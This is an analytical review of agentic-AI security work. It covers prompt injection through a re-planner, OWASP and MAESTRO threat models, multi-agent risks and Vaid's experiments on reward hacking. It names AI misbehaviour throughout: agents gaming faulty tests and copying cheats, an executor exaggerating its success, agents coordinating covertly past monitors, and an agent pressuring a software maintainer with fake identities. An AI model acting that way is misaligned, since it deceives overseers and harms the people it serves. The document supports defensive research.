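They don't discuss what happens if those results contain an injection. Suppose the page that should hold the company report instead shows a notice that the report has moved, and that readers must email the latest board papers to a given address to get access. The re-planner reads the notice while deciding how to recover. If it follows the notice, it adds a step that emails the board papers. The agent then has the main weakness of ReAct again, because outside text has influenced its choice of actions. An attacker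 who controls the page can also cause the failure that triggers the re-planning.

Giving the executor one tool at a time doesn't solve this, because the new plan determines which tool it gets. The paper recommends Plan-then-Execute largely because attackers can't reach the plan, but it also recommends re-planning, which can let them reach it again. It praises ACE, a research design in which the plan cannot change once execution begins, but doesn't compare ACE with its own re-planner.

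Other parts of the paper suggest ways to reduce the risk. The original plan can include alternatives, such as "If Tool A fails, attempt Tool B". Del Rosario and colleagues propose this mainly so that the agent can recover from predictable failures without a new plan, but it also improves security. An attacker may be able to influence which branch the agent takes, but can't add a new one. A builder could also apply the idea of a quarantined model and give the re-planner only a result from a short fixed list, such as "not found" or "timed out". If the re-planner must read outside text, a verifier or a person should check each new plan, and the agent's role should still limit its tools.

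All of these measures make the agent less adaptable. A re-planner that receives only "not found" can't act on a genuine notice that the report has moved. That limitation seems acceptable for an agent that can send confidential files, but probably not for one that only searches public websites.

The LangGraph sample leaves out the re-planner, so it avoids the problem. The AutoGen sample has a similar loop. If a program's output contains "Error:", an agent reads the output and rewrites the program. A program that prints text from a malicious web page could trigger a rewrite and give the attacker's instructions to the agent that writes the code, leaving the container as the main protection.

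### What the paper measures

Del Rosario and colleagues did not test their design and report no figures of their own for how often attacks succeed, how often the agent completes its task or what it costs. They write that the security benefit is "not merely theoretical", but they support this with the design of ACE rather than a test result. Much of their argument about injection relies on a single article by Adnan Masood about isolating language models.

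The paper's few performance figures come from other sources and don't measure resistance to attack. The paper cites an article by Dave Patten for the estimate that planning a complex task can use 3,000 to 4,500 tokens, the word fragments that models process and providers charge for. The figure of up to 3.6 times faster comes from work on LLMCompiler, a system that runs independent steps at the same time.

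Planning plausibly saves money, but that depends on how the agent is built. The paper compares one model call per plan with one call per action under ReAct. However, its LangGraph sample also calls a model for every step, so any saving comes from a cheaper model rather than fewer calls. A re-planner adds another call after each step and has to process a growing history.

If the planner never sees outside text and nothing can alter the plan, injected text can't add a step to it. This follows from the design, but testing is needed to measure how much harm an attacker can do within the planned steps and how many tasks fail because the agent can't adapt. A fair test would give ReAct and Plan-then-Execute agents the same model, tasks and attacks, with and without re-planning. It should count altered messages and wrong recipients as successful attacks, because counting only unplanned tool calls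 would make Plan-then-Execute look safer than it is.

### OWASP's guide for builders

The paper covers one design in depth, whereas OWASP's guide for builders covers the whole life of an agent. OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications Guide 1.0* (2025) came out at the end of July 2025, about two months before the paper, as a practical companion to the threat guide. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Launches Agentic AI Security Guidance*, its advice includes these measures:

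- During design, tell the model to be wary of attempts to override its instructions, and require the user to log in when an agent needs to work in their browser.
- For access, use OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited permissions, and use managed identity services so that the agent doesn't have to store passwords or keys.
- Before release, scan outside code for known flaws and have testers attack the agent regularly.
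- Once the agent is running, keep it in a sandbox, record what it does and monitor its behaviour.

Warning the model about overrides is the kind of protection that Del Rosario and colleagues consider unreliable. It does little harm as an extra layer, but a builder shouldn't depend on it. The guide also seems to support their main idea. SecurityCareers.help's *Securing the Autonomous Frontier*, an unsigned summary on a promotional site, reports that the guide recommends keeping an agent's choice of actions separate from its processing of untrusted data, with Google's CaMeL system as the example. It also lists short-lived credentials and an emergency switch that cuts off an agent's access.

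OWASP released *Securing Agentic Applications V2* on 10 November 2026. It covers secure design, identity and access, protection of running agents, supply chains and testing, for both single agents and groups of agents. Version 1.0 already dealt with nearly all of these subjects, so any important differences are likely to be in the detailed recommendations. OWASP's description gives identity and access more prominence than before, which fits the problems with long-lived keys described in the threat guide.

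OWASP's web pages for the two versions list no individual authors. Del Rosario's role as co-lead of the Initiative does not show that he wrote any of the first version or worked on the second. The Initiative also offers code samples and a hacking exercise called FinBot, which Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe as central to its teaching for builders and defenders.

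## What changes when several agents work together?

A builder can split one job between several agents, each of which reads what the others write. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (April 2025) is the Initiative's main text on such multi-agent systems, in which two or more agents exchange messages or act on a shared environment. It applies the threat guide's list to groups of agents. OWASP's web page for the multi-agent guide lists no contributors, so Del Rosario's part in it is unclear.

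A later playbook for practitioners reworks the guide's material. MAESTRO's *Changelog* (2026) dates the playbook to February 2026 and lists version 1.0 of the guide as a source. The playbook is updated independently of OWASP, so its wording and numbering may differ from the guide's.

The playbook's MAESTRO *Overview* lists what gets harder with more agents. Each agent may have its own accounts and keys, which someone has to manage. A compromised agent can mislead others that trust it, and investigators may struggle to work out which agent contributed which step to a decision. There are also more channels to attack, since the number of possible pairs rises from six with four agents to 120 with sixteen.

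### The seven layers of MAESTRO

Ken Huang, a fellow of the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, introduced the threat-modelling method MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) two months before OWASP's guide. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, argues that older methods miss much of what agents do. Microsoft's STRIDE, for example, sorts threats into six kinds, such as spoofing and tampering, but doesn't explicitly cover how agents affect one another. MAESTRO divides a system into seven layers, and the analyst looks for threats in each. In the table, the first example comes from OWASP's expense-claim case and the others from Huang.

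| Layer | What it contains | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation model | The language model | The model treats two identical expense claims differently |
| 2. Data operations | Databases and document search | An attacker plants false data |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The toolkits that developers use to build agents | A software library contains malicious code |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The servers or cloud services that run the agents | An attacker who gets into one part moves on to others |
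| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | An attacker feeds the monitoring system false data to hide an incident |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that cut across all the other layers | An attacker corrupts a security agent's data so that it misses attacks |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The applications and marketplaces where agents meet users and other agents | A malicious agent poses as a legitimate service |

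In its threat guide, OWASP describes MAESTRO as a comprehensive extension of STRIDE but doesn't use it, partly because MAESTRO also covers ordinary software and machine-learning threats. That breadth is more useful in the multi-agent guide, because a single failure in a multi-agent system can pass through several kinds of component.

### The invented expense rule

The playbook describes threats that cross layers as the most valuable findings of a MAESTRO analysis. MAESTRO's *Cross-Layer Threat Scenarios* explains why, using an example from OWASP's guide in which an agent processes employees' expense claims. The company's real policy requires a receipt for anything over $25.

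1. The language model invents a rule that claims under $1,000 need no receipt. It states the rule confidently and gives it a section number. This happens in layer 1.
2. The agent's software saves the statement in working memory, which feeds the document search in layer 2. When the agent next looks up the receipt policy, the search returns the invented rule because its wording is close to the question. Nothing marks it as the model's own invention.
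3. An employee claims $950 without a receipt. The agent reads the rule, concludes that the claim complies and uses its payment tool, in layer 3.
4. A human reviewer in layer 5 checks only a sample of decisions, so the company may pay many such claims before anyone notices.

Specialists who each checked one layer could easily miss this. A model reviewer would note that models make things up, but wouldn't know where the false information goes next. A database reviewer would look for outside attackers, and a tool reviewer would see the right tool receive a valid request. Tests could miss it too, because the model might state the correct policy 99 times out of 100.

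The playbook also claims that no single-layer analysis would have found the whole chain. That may be true, but a builder can break the chain without finding all of it. The payment system could reject any claim over $25 without a receipt, regardless of the agent's output. OWASP already advises letting the system that receives a request decide whether to allow it. Tracing faults across layers matters more when ordinary code can't check a rule, such as one requiring that a dinner be for business.

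The example also involves only one agent. It explains how an error travels between the parts of a system, but not what a second agent would change.

### ElizaOS and the Model Context Protocol

MAESTRO's *Case Studies* summarises the guide's two other cases and notes that all three are plausible scenarios, not real incidents. ElizaOS is a framework for agents that make blockchain transactions. A malicious plugin could steal the keys to an agent's wallet, or a faulty agent could repeat a costly transaction endlessly. Several agents reacting to the same market signals could also unintentionally crash a token's price. The playbook calls this "emergent collusion", although the agents act independently. Blockchain transactions are almost impossible to reverse, so the playbook recommends hard spending limits and automatic cut-offs.

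The third case covers the Model Context Protocol. A fake server could feed an agent false data or collect confidential information, and an impostor could connect to a real server and use its tools. A vague description of a tool's inputs could lead the agent and the server to interpret the same request differently. The recommended defences are proof of identity on both sides, strict checks on data formats and limits on network access to the server.

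### A clash of threat numbers

Threat numbers T1 to T15 mean the same thing across these texts, but the later ones do not. In version 1.1 of OWASP's threat guide, T16 is abuse of the protocols that link agents and T17 is supply chain compromise. In the playbook, T16 is inconsistent behaviour by a model and T17 is a document search that returns outdated policy.

The playbook therefore conflicts with the threat guide, but it is less certain that OWASP's own two guides conflict with each other. MAESTRO's *Threat Taxonomy* describes the numbers from T16 to T47 as local to the playbook and outside OWASP's official list, although the playbook's case studies present them as findings from OWASP's guide. Anyone using these texts together should refer to threats by name, not by number.

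### Gaps in the guide

Two of Del Rosario's later co-authors reviewed the guide four months after it appeared. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, propose 17 additional kinds of threat. By their assessment, OWASP's guide covers seven of these partly and ten not at all. Many involve the planner, executor and verifier roles that the two researchers and Del Rosario used the following month in their Plan-then-Execute paper. For example:

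- A planner overrides the verifier's objections and forces a risky step through.
- A verifier inherits permissions that allow it to carry out tasks as well as check them.
- An executor exaggerates its success so that the verifier won't undo its work.
- A task changes slightly each time one agent passes it to another, until the final action no longer matches the original goal.
- A security filter rewrites a database query and drops a detail, so the database returns the wrong data or even sensitive data.

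In the last example, the defence causes the harm, so a builder who adds a filter between agents should check how it affects legitimate messages.

Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt warned that AI could manipulate or blackmail the maintainers of public software on a large scale. A year later, in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, a single agent, Mythos 5, used a similar method on one project, creating fake identities to press a maintainer to accept malicious code.

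Some of the gaps that Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt find in the guide are unconvincing. They write that it treats hallucinations as isolated events, but the expense case is about an invented rule that spreads through a system. Several of their threats also overlap, and some, such as a planner that gives vague instructions, are mainly reliability problems. They support the list with short scenarios rather than experiments, but they do suggest tests. A builder could delay or corrupt messages to see whether the other agents cope, or plant false information in one agent and measure how far it spreads.

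OWASP is not known to have replied, and its website still offered version 1.0 of the guide in November 2026. The newer threat guide mentions "infectious backdoors", where one compromised agent spreads malicious logic to others. This partly overlaps with a threat on the researchers' list, but it may be unrelated to their review.

### Can safe agents form an unsafe system?

The same two researchers are among the main contributors to a broader paper, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025). The April 2026 version lists Del Rosario, Sotiropoulos and Katz among its 24 contributors but doesn't mark any of them as a major contributor. Readers can reasonably take the paper as a position Del Rosario supports, but not as his own argument.

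Its central claim is that security in multi-agent systems is "non-compositional", meaning that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. Suppose one agent can read a user's email and files but cannot contact anyone outside the company. A second agent can send messages outside but has no access to the files. Each satisfies Meta's Rule of Two, because neither combines private data, untrusted content and outside communication. But if the first agent can send messages through the second, the pair has all three. A malicious email could then cause the first agent to pass a confidential file to the second, which would send it outside the company.

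Schroeder de Witt and colleagues give several reasons why this happens. Agents may have information that others lack, a small fault can grow as it spreads through a network, and attackers can corrupt the shared data that agents use to coordinate. They also argue that monitoring has a basic limit, because agents could coordinate secretly through messages that look ordinary even to an overseer who can read all of them.

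They define multi-agent security as the study of threats that arise or grow when agents interact, either directly or through a shared environment. The field also includes defences and governance, the design of secure protocols, the trade-offs between security, performance and coordination, and the points where agents deal with people and institutions. This definition is so broad that it includes even a phishing attack on a developer if the attack puts the wider system at risk.

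The research agenda has six areas: environment design, provenance (where information comes from), protocols, monitoring, containment, and attribution (which agent caused what). The paper also proposes a three-layer governance framework. Its contributors see this work as a complement to MAESTRO, which catalogues known threats in working systems, while they try to anticipate threats rarely seen so far in practice. Anticipating threats gives builders time to prepare, but the threats are hard to rank because there are few incidents to count.

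One example, the email pair, is enough to show that safe agents *can* form an unsafe system. For a builder, the more important questions are how often this happens and whether testing each agent alone would reveal any sign of it.

### An experiment on cheating

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested something close to this in 17 preregistered experiments. They cover 20,111 agents, though this counts an agent again in each new round, and about 80% of the total ran on one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

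Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Its instructions were not to tailor its code to the tests, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An honest agent failed the test or reported the fault, while a cheating agent wrote code to produce the wrong answer that the test expected.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16. Each team shared a record of its members' work, which labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

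Another experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. The agents could see from the rejected code how to pass the test.

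Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Nothing carried an "accepted" label. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. But when the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

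These results are good evidence that tests on isolated agents can miss serious misbehaviour, but weaker evidence that the interaction itself causes it. In the first round, 33% of team agents cheated before they had seen any teammate's work, and Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone also cheated. In many of the other experiments, the agent only read a record that Vaid had prepared. A builder could therefore test for this weakness by showing a single agent a record that contains an accepted cheat, without running a team.

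### What the study means for deliberate attacks

The planted cheater in Vaid's experiments resembles a compromised agent in one respect, because it influenced others by example without giving them orders. Nobody in the experiments tried to steal data or inject malicious instructions. When the cheater also posted a message endorsing the cheat, the cheating rate hardly changed (53 of 84 agents, compared with 54 without the message). This suggests that a filter looking for malicious instructions could miss bad behaviour that spreads by example.

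But the cheat let each agent pass a test that honest work could not pass. Leaking a confidential file would not usually help an agent with its task, so the 94% figure is weak evidence of how often agents would copy a data theft. All the tasks were also programming problems with one faulty test.

The study raises doubts about two defences OWASP recommends against poisoned messages: cryptographic checks on who sent a message, and agreement between several agents before critical decisions. The checks would stop an impostor, but in Vaid's teams the bad example came from a genuine teammate. Agreement could make things worse, since agents that had all copied the same cheat would approve one another's work.

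Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. In one experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning when the record had already labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. Vaid therefore recommends that warnings reach the team before the system accepts any work, and that the system accept code only after it passes hidden tests, though Vaid did not test the second measure. Hidden tests should also help against a compromised agent, which could no longer get bad code accepted just by fitting it to the tests it can see.
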